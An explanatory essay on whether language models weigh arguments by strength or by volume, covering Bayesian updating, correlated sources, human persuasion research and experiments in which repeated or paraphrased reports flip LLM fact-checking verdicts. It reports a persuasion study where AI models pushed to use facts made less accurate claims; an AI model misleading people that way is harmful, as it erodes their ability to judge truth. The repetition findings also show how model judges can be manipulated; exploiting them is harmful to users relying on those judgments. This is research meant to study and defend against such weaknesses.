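# Do Language Models Update on the Strength of Arguments or on Their Volume?

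## What would it mean to update on strength and not on volume?

Large language models are programs that generate text by predicting what comes next. People increasingly use them to read and evaluate text. A search assistant reads a dozen web pages to answer a question, a grading model picks the better of two essays, and some plans for supervising advanced AI have one model weigh the arguments of others. In each case the model gives a judgment that it might not have given without the text it read. Researchers call this in-context updating, because the change comes from the text in the prompt while the model's trained parameters stay the same. A judgment can change because the text contains good reasons or because there is a lot of text.

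Suppose someone asks a model whether a food supplement lowers blood pressure, and the prompt contains eleven documents. One describes a large, careful trial that found no effect. The other ten, from ten news outlets, say the supplement works, but they all reprint the same press release from the manufacturer. A careful reader would weigh the trial against one press release rather than count ten documents against one.

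Such reprints are common in news archives. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, ran a duplicate detector over 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the archive and the detector missed every test copy that a language model had reworded. Among 150 detected pairs, the most common causes were news-agency stories (52) and sharing within one media group (40). Press releases accounted for eight pairs, and 27 were false matches.

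*Argument strength* is how far an argument or report should shift a careful reader's probability, given its reliability and relevance. *Argument volume* is how much supporting text there is, and it has four forms: length in words, repetition of the same content, the number of passages (separate records the text arrives in), and the number of apparent sources (outlets or authors that seem to stand behind it). Ten reprints of a report raise all four at once, so it is hard to tell which one caused a model's reaction. Experimenters can vary one form at a time. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, kept the same 160 words in the same order and changed only whether the model received them as one record or as four. Metales and colleagues printed three identical reports under one outlet's name in one condition and under three names in another.

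### What counts as a model's belief

To tell whether a model has updated, experimenters use three measures of what it believed before and after. The simplest is the answer itself, such as True or False, but this is coarse. A model that goes from 55% to 95% confidence answers "True" both times, and a model near 50% can switch answers for a trivial reason. The second measure is a stated probability, which the model writes when asked. The third is token probability. A token is a word or part of a word, and at every step a model assigns a probability to each token that could follow, so an experimenter can see how likely the model was to give each of two rival answers. Liu and colleagues did this with two complete answers of matched length and took the first answer's share of their combined likelihood.

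The three can disagree. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, showed models a record of 64 coin tosses and varied the proportion of heads. Llama-3.1-8B's token probability for the next toss followed that proportion with a slope of 0.74, where 1 means following it fully. When asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, the same model and two others of similar size hardly used the record, with slopes between 0.02 and 0.32. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) describes a similar gap in simulated consumer choices, where the demand curve based on the probabilities a model stated for its own choices differed markedly from the one based on the choices it made.

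*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether a single belief can explain a model's answers and decisions. Each model received sixteen differently worded questions and decisions about the same case, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. For the most capable models, a single hidden number between 0 and 1 accounted well for all the replies. One stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of replies in the best models, and much less in weak ones. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter check, that once an observer knows the stated probability, the model's action should add no information about what is true. For strong current models, then, a stated probability is a reasonable stand-in for belief. With small models, a result that appears in only one of the three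 measures deserves some suspicion. These findings don't settle whether models believe things the way people do, but the experiments don't depend on the answer.

### Evidence on an additive scale

The standard for a correct update is Bayes' rule, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is odds of 1 and 75% is odds of 3. On learning something new, a reader should multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the new evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

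log-odds after = log-odds before + log [ P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false) ]

Turing (2015) used this method to test guesses about cipher keys in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a Second World War paper that was not typeset until 2015. He measured evidence in "decibans", ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. His teaching example concerns a man who may have died of heart failure. Before any evidence, the odds are 1 to 4, or −6 decibans. The man's death in bed adds 4.3 decibans, his father's death from heart failure adds 3.8, and his ground-floor bedroom adds 10. The total is about 12 decibans, or odds of 16 to 1. Turing specified that, for the scores to be added, the three facts must be independent of one another among men who died of heart failure, and also among men who did not. Reports that meet this condition are called independent reports,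 meaning that once the truth is fixed, an error in one does not make an error in another more likely.

Suppose a reader starts at even odds, or log-odds of 0, and a source's reports are right 65% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. With natural logarithms, one report in favour adds ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 and brings the reader to 65%. Three independent reports in favour add 1.86, which brings the reader to 86.5%. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, the reader should stay at 65%. Once the first report is in favour, a copy will also be in favour whether the claim is true or false, so both probabilities in the formula are 1 and the logarithm of their ratio is 0.

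A single report that is right 95% of the time adds ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 to the log-odds. It takes five independent 65% reports to outweigh it, since four add only 2.48 and five add 3.10. No number of copies of one 65% report can outweigh it. In the supplement case, suppose the trial is right 95% of the time and the press release 65%. Starting from even odds, the correct log-odds that the supplement works are 0.62 − 2.94 = −2.32, a probability of about 9%. A reader who takes the ten reprints for independent reports gets 6.19 − 2.94 = 3.25, a probability of about 96%. This error is called double counting, and people make it too.

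Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that a model cannot, in general, avoid double counting by examining the text. Consider two reports that both say yes, each from a source that is right 70% of the time. If the second copies the first, the correct probability is 70%. If the two are independent, it is 84.5%. The text is the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only the text must give the same answer to both, and that answer will miss one of the correct values by at least 7.2 percentage points. Similar wording can suggest copying but doesn't prove it. A fully rewritten press release looks like independent confirmation, and two honest laboratories may describe the same result in nearly the same words.

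Some systems do the arithmetic of updating outside the language model. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecaster in which a language model judges how well each piece of evidence fits either outcome, and code adds up the log-odds. The code can multiply the sum by a constant below 1 to reduce overconfidence. This is a crude fix for double counting, because it shrinks independent evidence by the same proportion as copied evidence.

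### Reports that share part of their origin

Many real reports fall between pure copies and fully independent accounts. For example, three journalists may attend the same briefing and each take their own notes. If the speaker was wrong, all three reports will tend to be wrong. The second and third reports still add some evidence, because they help correct mistakes in the first journalist's notes.

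*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much agreeing reports from the same source should count. In its setting, a source forms a view on a yes-or-no question, and each of its reports may misstate that view. Each report on its own is right 65% of the time. The correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source varies from 0 (their errors are unrelated) to 1 (they are right or wrong together). The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth. The last column converts that value into a probability, starting from even odds.

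| Correlation of correctness | Second report adds | Third report adds | All three are worth | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 86.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 74.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 | 68.8% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 65.0% |

In the second row, the correlation of 0.3 arises when the source is right 74.9% of the time and each report misreports the source's view 19.9% of the time. Three agreeing reports leave little doubt about what the source thinks and raise the reader's confidence to 74.1%. A hundred more could not raise it above 74.9%, because even a reader who knew the source's view for certain would not know whether the source was right. So in this setting, no number of agreeing reports from that one source can provide more evidence than about 1.77 independent reports.

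An older and simpler formula covers numerical estimates, such as forecasts of sales. If the errors of *k* estimates follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the estimates together are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. As *k* grows this approaches 1/ρ and never passes it. At ρ = 0.3, ten estimates count as 2.7, a hundred as 3.26, and the ceiling is 3.33. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits of this kind and called them "remarkably low". The formula is only a guide where reports say yes or no. For three agreeing reports it gives 1.875 and 1.364 at correlations of 0.3 and 0.6, somewhat above the exact 1.70 and 1.27, and for long runs of reports it is far too generous.

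Bara adds that when several instances of one model read the same document, they may misread it in the same way. The correlation then comes from the shared model as well as the document. This lowers the ceiling further, and running more instances does not average out the shared error.

Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine whose forecasts of advertising pages had a mean correlation of 0.60. By the formula, thirteen such forecasters are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. That estimate is probably too low, because the formula requires the correlation between the forecasters' errors, and 0.60 is the correlation between their forecasts. Good forecasters will agree partly because they are right.

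### When more text is more evidence

A model should therefore sometimes respond to volume. Three laboratories that independently reach the same result deserve nearly three times the weight of one, and a model that counts similar reports only once would discard two of them. Shao and colleagues measured the error of such counting rules as the average squared distance from the exact probability. With six reports from two sources, counting every report in full gives an error of 0 at a correlation of 0 and 0.0296 at a correlation of 1. Using only the earliest report from each source gives an error of 0.0447 at a correlation of 0 and 0 at a correlation of 1. At a correlation of 0.3, using only the earliest reports gives a larger error than counting them all, 0.0235 against 0.0092, even though it seems more careful. Taking the majority view within each source and counting that once gives an error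 of only 0.0052 at the same correlation.

Philosophers have had a version of this dispute about experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argued that a novice faced with disagreeing experts should not simply side with the majority, since opinions that are not independent of one another need not add weight. Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), accepts that siding with the majority is often a bad idea but denies that the principle behind Goldman's argument holds in general. Barnett offers a criterion that fits the arithmetic above fairly well. If one could have predicted with certainty that a group of thinkers would agree, their shared belief carries only as much weight as the belief of one of them would alone.

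Even a reprint can partly pass Barnett's test. Suppose editors check press releases before running them, and each reprints 30% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. A reprint is then evidence for the claim, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and adds ln(1.5) = 0.41 to the log-odds. Ten editors who check separately would together add much more. A reprint adds nothing if it is a pure copy, meaning that it would have appeared just the same had the claim been false. Whether real reprints are pure copies depends on how newsrooms handle press releases, so a model that gives them slightly more than zero weight is not obviously making a mistake.

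A longer argument, too, ought to persuade more if it adds a premise, a source or an answer to an objection. Extra evidence can also rightly make a belief firmer without changing its current probability. Li and colleagues compare one head in two tosses with twenty heads in forty. An observer with no initial view about the coin should predict heads with probability 50% in both cases. After one more head, though, the first prediction should rise to 60% and the second only to about 51%.

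### What a fair test has to hold fixed

Volume and strength often increase together, so an experiment that adds text and finds that the answer changes can't show whether volume or strength caused the change. It has to vary one factor and hold the others constant, and there are four factors to track.

A test of volume has to hold content constant, because a second passage that rewords the first and adds a new detail is no longer mere repetition. Liu and colleagues do this by using a fixed 160 words. A further control holds the packaging constant. Every prompt had six slots with identical labels and separators and the same total length, and the only difference was whether the words filled one slot or four.

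A test must also account for the reliability of the sources, because three reports from the BBC, Reuters and the Associated Press are not equivalent to three from unknown outlets. A model may also already know the answer, and that knowledge will then mask the effect of the reports. Metales and colleagues therefore included claims about invented people in invented outlets, for which the reports are almost the only evidence the model has.

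Origin is the easiest requirement for experimenters to overlook. If the prompt does not reveal where the reports come from, Bara's proof applies and there is no single correct answer. A model that moves from 65% towards 86% on three similar reports of hidden origin may be double counting, or it may be making a sensible guess that some of them are independent. Shao and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by stating in their prompts the starting probability, the reliability of each report, the correlation within a source and the origin of every line, so any departure from the exact figure is the model's error. Under these conditions, some 2026 models come very close to the exact weights and others miss them widely. The prompts are less realistic as a result, since ordinary search results do not state how their errors are correlated.

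Ten copies make a longer prompt than one, and a model might react to the length itself. To control for this, Metales and colleagues placed three copies among seven reports about unrelated claims, which made the prompt as long as the one with ten copies.

The standard can also come from the model itself. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) uses token probabilities to measure how likely a model finds a piece of evidence under each of two hypotheses, then checks whether the model's log-odds shift accordingly. In one item, the hypotheses are that a speaker's favourite author is Shakespeare or that it is Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker mentions liking "social observers". Across 6,460 comparisons per model, in models of up to about 15 billion parameters without chat training, expected and actual shifts were positively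 correlated, more so in larger models, but the actual shifts were smaller than expected in every model. The method needs no outside answer key, but it has two weaknesses for the present question. First, counting every report three times would triple every update, and the correlation would stay the same. Second, a model that mistook a reprint for new evidence would still pass if its update was consistent with that mistake.

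A fair test must include both copies of a report and independent reports, and must make the origin of each clear. A model that ignored every report after the first would score perfectly on copies, but it would also treat three independent trials as one. A test that used only copies could not distinguish this model from one that weighs evidence correctly.

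## Do people respond to the strength of arguments or to their number?

Psychologists tested the effects of argument quality and number separately long before language models existed, and researchers who test models have borrowed several of their designs. The best-known experiment is in Petty and Cacioppo's *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984). They gave 168 undergraduates a message in favour of a new comprehensive exam for students at their university. The message contained three or nine arguments, either all strong or all weak. Half of the students read that the exam would start the next year, so they might have to sit it, while the other half read that it would start in ten years. They then rated the proposal on nine-point scales such as good to bad and wise to foolish.

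Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014), in *"Top 10" reasons*, quote examples of strong and weak arguments. A strong one was that the national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating if it introduced the exam. A weak one was that requiring the exam of graduate students but not undergraduates was analogous to racial discrimination.

Students with nothing at stake responded mainly to the number of arguments. Quality made little difference to them, and nine weak arguments persuaded them more than three strong ones. Quality mattered more to students who might have to sit the exam. Nine strong arguments persuaded them more than three strong ones, but nine weak arguments persuaded them less than three weak ones.

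The involved students responded correctly to the strong arguments by the additive standard, since six more good reasons should persuade a reader more. Their response to the weak ones is harder to justify, because a worthless argument should add nothing to the log-odds, and nine should therefore have the same effect as three. But a reader might reasonably infer that someone who offers nine bad reasons has no good one.

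The same paper contains a second experiment, on a proposal to raise tuition fees, which Petty (2020) summarises in a set of slides, *The Elaboration Likelihood Model*. Students read three strong arguments, three weak ones or all six, and the increase would affect either their own university or a distant one. Students reading about the distant university responded to the number of arguments and were most favourable after reading all six. Those whose own fees were at risk responded to the strength of the arguments, and adding the three weak ones to the three strong ones did not increase their support.

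### Careful weighing and shortcuts

Petty and Cacioppo explain these results with the elaboration likelihood model, set out in full in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986). Elaboration means how carefully a person thinks about the information relevant to an issue, and it ranges from no thought at all to scrutiny of every argument. It depends on motivation (whether the issue affects them) and ability (whether they know enough and can concentrate). People tend to weigh the arguments when both are high (the central route) and to rely on cues when either is low (the peripheral route). These cues include an attractive speaker, an expert source or the number of arguments. Under the model, attitudes formed by the central route should last longer, predict behaviour better and hold up better against opposing arguments.

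The number of arguments is a convenient cue because readers can see it at a glance. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, point out that readers often notice a flaw in an argument only after assessing it carefully. Relying on number can be reasonable, since nobody has time to examine every message and positions with many arguments may well be right more often than positions with few.

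In the model, number can also work through the central route, because more arguments give a careful reader more to think about. This helps explain a result that seems to contradict the 1984 experiment. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave readers two or six arguments from a likeable or an unlikeable speaker. Six arguments changed involved readers' opinions more than two did, while uninvolved readers responded to the speaker's likeability and not to the number. An effect of number therefore doesn't by itself show that readers weren't thinking carefully. Replication has also been uneven. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987) compared three and nine arguments of moderate quality, and created involvement by letting students vote on their own exam questions. The number of arguments had no significant overall effect.

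The same ambiguity affects a mock-jury experiment by Calder, Insko and Yandell (1974). Participants read one, four or seven arguments from the prosecution and one, four or seven from the defence, then rated how guilty the defendant was. *15 reasons you should read this article!* (Catapano, 2023) reports that more prosecution arguments raised the ratings of guilt and more defence arguments lowered them. But the arguments were all different, so a perfectly careful juror's ratings would have changed in the same direction.

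Petty and Cacioppo's definition of a "strong" argument also limits what their 1984 result shows. They selected their arguments by pilot testing and called an argument strong if it mostly produced favourable thoughts in people who considered it. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) objects that this definition makes an argument strong because it persuades, whether or not it should. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* presents experimental evidence that the materials mix up how well an argument supports its conclusion with how desirable the promised outcome is. For example, one argument predicts a top rating from the accrediting board, which most students would like however doubtful the prediction. The 1984 result therefore shows that involved readers respond to what arguments say, but it is weaker evidence that they respond to strength in the sense of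 how far an argument should move a careful reader.

In *Persuasion by a Single Route*, Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) reject the division into two routes. They argue that people treat a cue such as a speaker's expertise as evidence and reason from it to a conclusion, just as they do from an argument. This fits the arithmetic of updating rather well, because the number of sources is sometimes good evidence, but people still need to be able to tell when it isn't.

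### Repeating a statement makes it seem truer

The simplest case is repetition alone, which produces the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of true and false trivia statements. Minutes or weeks later, they rate the truth of a second list, which mixes statements from the first with new ones. They tend to rate the repeated statements as truer, although repetition adds no new information.

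Dechêne and colleagues, in *The Truth About the Truth* (2010), combined 51 studies of the illusory truth effect, the tendency to rate statements as truer when they are repeated. People rated repeated statements 0.49 standard deviations truer than new ones, and rated the same statement 0.39 standard deviations truer the second time than the first. These effects are moderate, but large enough to tip a close judgment. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Fazio and colleagues found in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015) that repetition raised ratings even for false statements that contradicted what participants knew.

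Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times. The second exposure did the most to make the statements seem true, and each later exposure added less than the one before. People in these experiments therefore treated a repeat as some evidence, but weaker evidence than an independent report.

### Many reports from one source

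Participants in illusory truth experiments aren't told where the statements come from. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports experiments in which they were told, with a design close to the case of the ten outlets and the single press release. Participants read several articles that agreed on a conclusion, such as a forecast for Japan's economy. Each article relied on a different primary source in the "true consensus" condition, while all of them relied on the same one in the "false consensus" condition. Across four experiments, participants were about equally confident in the conclusion in both conditions, even right after saying that a true consensus was more believable than a false one.

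Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022), in *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus*, suspected that participants had doubted whether the different primary sources were independent. Four economists, for instance, may all use the same government statistics. When the researchers made it clear that the data were independent, participants distinguished better between true and false consensus. Some of the original illusion may therefore have been reasonable caution about sources that the materials had not clearly shown to be independent.

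Enke and Zimmermann (2019) removed that uncertainty in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*. Participants were paid for estimating an unknown number accurately. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent and equally reliable signal about it, so the best estimate was close to the average of the four. One group saw the four signals. The other saw A's signal and three reports from intermediaries, who had averaged A's signal with B's, with C's and with D's. The participants knew all of this and could recover the original signals with simple arithmetic.

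Suppose A's signal is 40 and the other three are all 20. The correct average is 25. The second group sees 40, 30, 30 and 30, and anyone who averages those gets 32.5. This gives A's signal a weight of 62.5% and each of the others 12.5%, when all four should get 25%. Enke and Zimmermann call this kind of double counting correlation neglect. Many participants made this mistake, but individuals differed widely, with some close to the correct answer and others close to the naive average.

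Most people who made the error could do the calculation but didn't notice that anything needed correcting. Their estimates improved greatly when the experimenters simplified the problem by using fewer signals, or drew attention to the signals behind the reports. This is more hopeful than if people had been unable to do the calculation, because a prompt or a better display of sources can fix a failure to notice.

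### When extra arguments backfire

Giving people more arguments doesn't always persuade them more, and sometimes it persuades them less. Weaver and colleagues compared real "top 10 reasons" campaigns with shortened versions that kept only the two or three strongest reasons. The table gives average intentions on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Campaign and readers | Strongest reasons only | All ten reasons |
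|---|---|---|
| Quit smoking, 34 smokers | 5.36 | 3.90 |
| Vote, 107 students | 6.25 | 5.54 |
| Exercise, readers who enjoy thinking hard | 4.99 | 3.66 |
| Exercise, readers who do not | 4.21 | 4.62 (no significant difference) |

The discarded reasons were true and relevant. One was that a non-smoker's clothes and car smell better. Weaver and colleagues think that readers average the reasons when they should add them. Participants in the smoking study rated the seriousness of the two strongest reasons at 6.61 and of the other eight at 5.79. Using all ten lowers the average to about 5.95, even though it gives a smoker eight more reasons to quit. If reasons should be added, averaging them is also a mistake, in the opposite direction from counting them. People fail to anticipate this mistake in others. When 34 other participants had to choose a campaign to persuade smokers, 88% picked the list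 of ten.

The samples are small, with only 54 people in the exercise study, so the sizes of these differences are not very reliable, but another study supports their direction. *Argument Integration and Attitude-Change* (Friedrich et al., 1996) separately varied involvement, the number of strong arguments and the number of weak ones, and found that weak arguments made a message less persuasive. The weak arguments in this study were poor ones, which makes being less persuaded easier to defend, because a silly claim gives people a reason to doubt the speaker's other claims, including those that are hard to check.

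Suspicion of the speaker can also cancel the benefit of number. In one of Catapano's experiments, 374 participants read either one or ten positive reviews of a restaurant, all by the same reviewer. Those who read ten thought the reviewer more expert but also more biased, and their attitudes to the restaurant were no different from those of participants who read one. In another experiment, 969 participants read between one and ten reviews, and perceived expertise and bias had both already risen by the second. Most participants (84%) expected a reviewer to post only once. So people can give ten reports from one source no more weight than one, at least when the shared source is obvious and the repetition looks odd, which it doesn't when ten news outlets carry the same story.

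### Facts per conversation

The largest study so far of what persuades people, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), used language models as the persuaders. Nineteen models discussed 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom, under instructions to use strategies such as moral appeals, evidence that other people agree, or facts. The instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence persuaded people most. Across all conditions, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation was a good predictor of how far opinions moved, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion.

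Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, considers this good news for human rationality, because the models persuaded people with reasons rather than psychological tricks. The results on accuracy make that harder to accept. The more persuasive models were less accurate, and the instruction to use facts also lowered accuracy. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under the others. Accuracy was unrelated to persuasive effect, and telling a model to persuade regardless of the truth did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims were not what persuaded people. But participants don't seem to have given inaccurate claims less weight either. They had little chance to check claims during a conversation, so this may reflect their situation more than their judgment.

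The study did not hold the quality of the claims fixed while varying their number, so the correlation would look much the same whether participants were sensibly weighing a large amount of apparent evidence or just counting claims.

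## Does repeating one report make a model believe it?

Repeating a report is a much cleaner test of volume than adding claims to a persuasive conversation, because a copy adds text but almost no information, while each extra claim also adds new information.

Metales and colleagues ran this test with 80 false claims about invented people. Each report was one sentence, such as "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima", attributed to an invented outlet such as the Metro Tribune. A language model acting as a fact-checker read the reports and answered True or False. It accepted false claims about as often as claims that were true in the experimenters' made-up world, so the experiment measures how much reports sway a model rather than how well it detects false claims.

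Four models judged the claims. Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and phi4 (14 billion) are small enough to run on a local computer, and the other two were Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With no report in the prompt, none of them accepted more than 1% of the claims. The table shows the share they accepted after reading identical reports from different outlets.

| Judge | 1 report | 3 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies |
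|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 55% | 44% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 78% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 86% | 85% |

Two extra copies of the report had a very large effect on the small models. Phi4 changed its verdict from False to True on 55 of the 80 claims and never from True to False. Gemini Flash already accepted nearly every claim after one report, so extra copies could change little. Gemini Pro changed 22 verdicts to True and 12 to False, a difference that is not statistically significant.

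Gemini Pro looked less resistant to repetition in a second run, where the judges could also answer "Unsure". It answered True to 11% of claims after one report and to 59% after three copies, and Unsure to the rest. With the same repetition, phi4's share of True answers rose from 33% to 96%. So forcing the models to choose between True and False does not cause the effect, and it seems to have hidden most of the effect in Gemini Pro.

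Both small models accepted fewer claims after ten copies of a report than after three. Prompt length may explain this for Llama 3.2, whose acceptance rate also fell to 40% when three copies were mixed with seven unrelated reports, but not for phi4, which accepted 93% in that control. Some of phi4's answers to long prompts exceeded the word limit and were counted as rejections, but without them it still accepted only 61% after ten copies. Another possible explanation is that ten identical reports look odd, much as ten reviews by one customer did to Catapano's participants, but nobody has tested this on these models.

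Prior knowledge gives models some protection against false reports. When a false claim contradicted a well-known fact, acceptance rose from 7% with no report to 24% with three copies for phi4, from 6% to 31% for Gemini Flash and from 6% to 16% for Gemini Pro. These increases include any effect of the first copy, as well as the effect of repeating it.

### Telling the model that the copies are one source

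Some of this response is defensible. Three outlets that print the same sentence have probably copied it, but they could have written it independently, since there are few ways to state a birthplace and the prompt did not include the origin of the reports. To rule out independent reporting, Metales and colleagues added a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. A reader who trusts the note should treat three copies as one report. The next table gives the results for this and several other variations.

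| What the judge read | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini Flash | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| The same, with the one-source note | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| The same, with a table of original sources | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three different wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
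| The same, with a note that they are rewrites | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

The note made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4. This is the clearest case of double counting in the experiment, because both models had the information they needed to avoid it and still accepted far more claims than after one report.

Gemini Pro overcorrected and accepted nothing, although it had accepted 64% of claims after one report. It also rejected every true claim that carried the note. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treats the note as a warning and does not count sources. A false note saying that the copies were independent had no significant effect, so notes only made it less likely to accept a claim. Its behaviour is easier to defend when it can answer Unsure, because it then gave that answer to every claim with the note and, similarly, to 89% of claims after a single report.

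Outlet names had a large effect on the small models. Three copies of a report from one outlet did not persuade Llama 3.2, so repetition affected this model only when the copies seemed to come from different outlets. For phi4, both the repetition and the extra outlets raised acceptance.

Different wording raised Gemini Pro's acceptance from 76% to 100% but lowered Llama 3.2's from 71% to 34%. Varied wording is reasonable evidence that reports are independent, but it is weak because anyone can reword a press release. When identical sentences came from Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News, acceptance fell to 55% for phi4 and 50% for Gemini Pro. This may also be reasonable, because three rival organisations would rarely write the same sentence independently.

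### A weak source repeated against a strong one

Nothing in those prompts contradicted the copies. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested a repeated report against one from a better source. They used 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two tables about a fictional person, place or product that disagreed on one value, such as Sarah Kim's date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values. They recorded the token probability of each answer with and without source labels, and showed the tables in both orders because many models favour one position.

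Based on the labels alone, the models fairly consistently gave the most weight to government bodies, then to newspapers, and the least to private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual.

The researchers then set one government table against three kinds of social media support. The second column shows how far, on average, the extra support moved the models' preference.

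| Support for the social media value | Shift in percentage points | Side the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 | Social media |
| One table that names two users | 6.2 | Government |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 | Social media |

Printing the table a second time accounted for nearly all of the effect. A second user should carry more weight than a second printing of the first user's table, because the second user might know something and the reprint adds no information. If the experiment had included only the first row, the result would have looked like deference to a majority.

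Both studies tested Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and their results seem to conflict. Three copies of a report from one outlet did not sway the model in Metales and colleagues' fact-checking task, but a second table from the same user changed its preference in Schuster and colleagues' study. The fact-checking model could reject a claim outright, whereas Schuster and colleagues' models had to pick one of two values, and their token probabilities could show even a slight preference. Metales and colleagues also used a compressed version of the model. Either difference might explain the conflict, so these results don't establish whether the model generally ignores or follows a source that repeats itself.

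Schuster and colleagues tried two fixes. The first was an instruction to assess the credibility of the sources, which ended "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." The instruction weakened the effect but in most cases did not restore the original ranking. The exception was the largest Llama model, which has 70 billion parameters.

The second repair was to train Gemma-3-4B to answer prompts containing a repeated table as the original model had answered the same prompts without the repetition. In tests that set a government table against one with no source, this training and a prompt about credibility together cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table. The training examples used only newspapers and individuals as sources, so the repair carried over to kinds of source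 the model hadn't been trained on. But every repeated table was an exact copy, so the tests can't show whether the trained model would still give proper weight to a second source with its own evidence.

### Repetition among real web pages

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested four models with real web text on disputed questions, such as whether nuclear power is renewable. Each model first answered with no documents. Naphade then added up to ten documents that opposed the answer, either distinct pages or paraphrases of a single page. In all four models, the paraphrases reversed the answer more often than the distinct pages did.

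| Model | Distinct documents | Paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 (a Flash version) | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Distinct documents did better on a second measure, though. When an answer did change, it took an average of 1.3 to 1.5 distinct documents, against 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases. That average leaves out every question on which the model kept its answer, so the figure for paraphrases may be higher only because they also changed some answers that were harder to change. Distinct pages also vary in quality, and a weak one could make the others less persuasive. The safest reading is that ten versions of one page were at least as persuasive as ten different pages, when they should have been much less persuasive.

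Duplicates seem to do less harm on ordinary factual questions. *CUE-R* (2026) tested Qwen-3 8B on 60 questions from HotpotQA, a standard factual benchmark, with one retrieved passage duplicated. Whether the copy came first, directly after the original or last, the answer changed between correct and incorrect on at most 6.7% of the questions. Passages retrieved for such questions seldom support different answers, so an extra copy has little opposing evidence to outweigh. The risk is probably greatest where the sources disagree or where the model knows nothing about the subject.

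### Illusory truth tests on models

*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) also tested for the illusory truth effect, in 1,000 people and in 1,000 participants simulated by a version of GPT-3 (text-davinci-003). The 100 statements ranged from obscure claims, such as that the Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches, to everyday ones, such as that most American homes have a fridge. Each participant first rated 32 statements, for instance on how interesting they were, and then rated a second set of 32, half of which they had already seen.

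Earlier exposure raised the truth rating of a middling statement by 0.26 points for people and 0.54 for GPT-3, on a scale from 1 to 6. It did not raise ratings of interest, sentiment or importance for either. The increase disappeared for both when the first rating was also about truth. For a time, these results suggested that language models had picked up the human effect in some detail.

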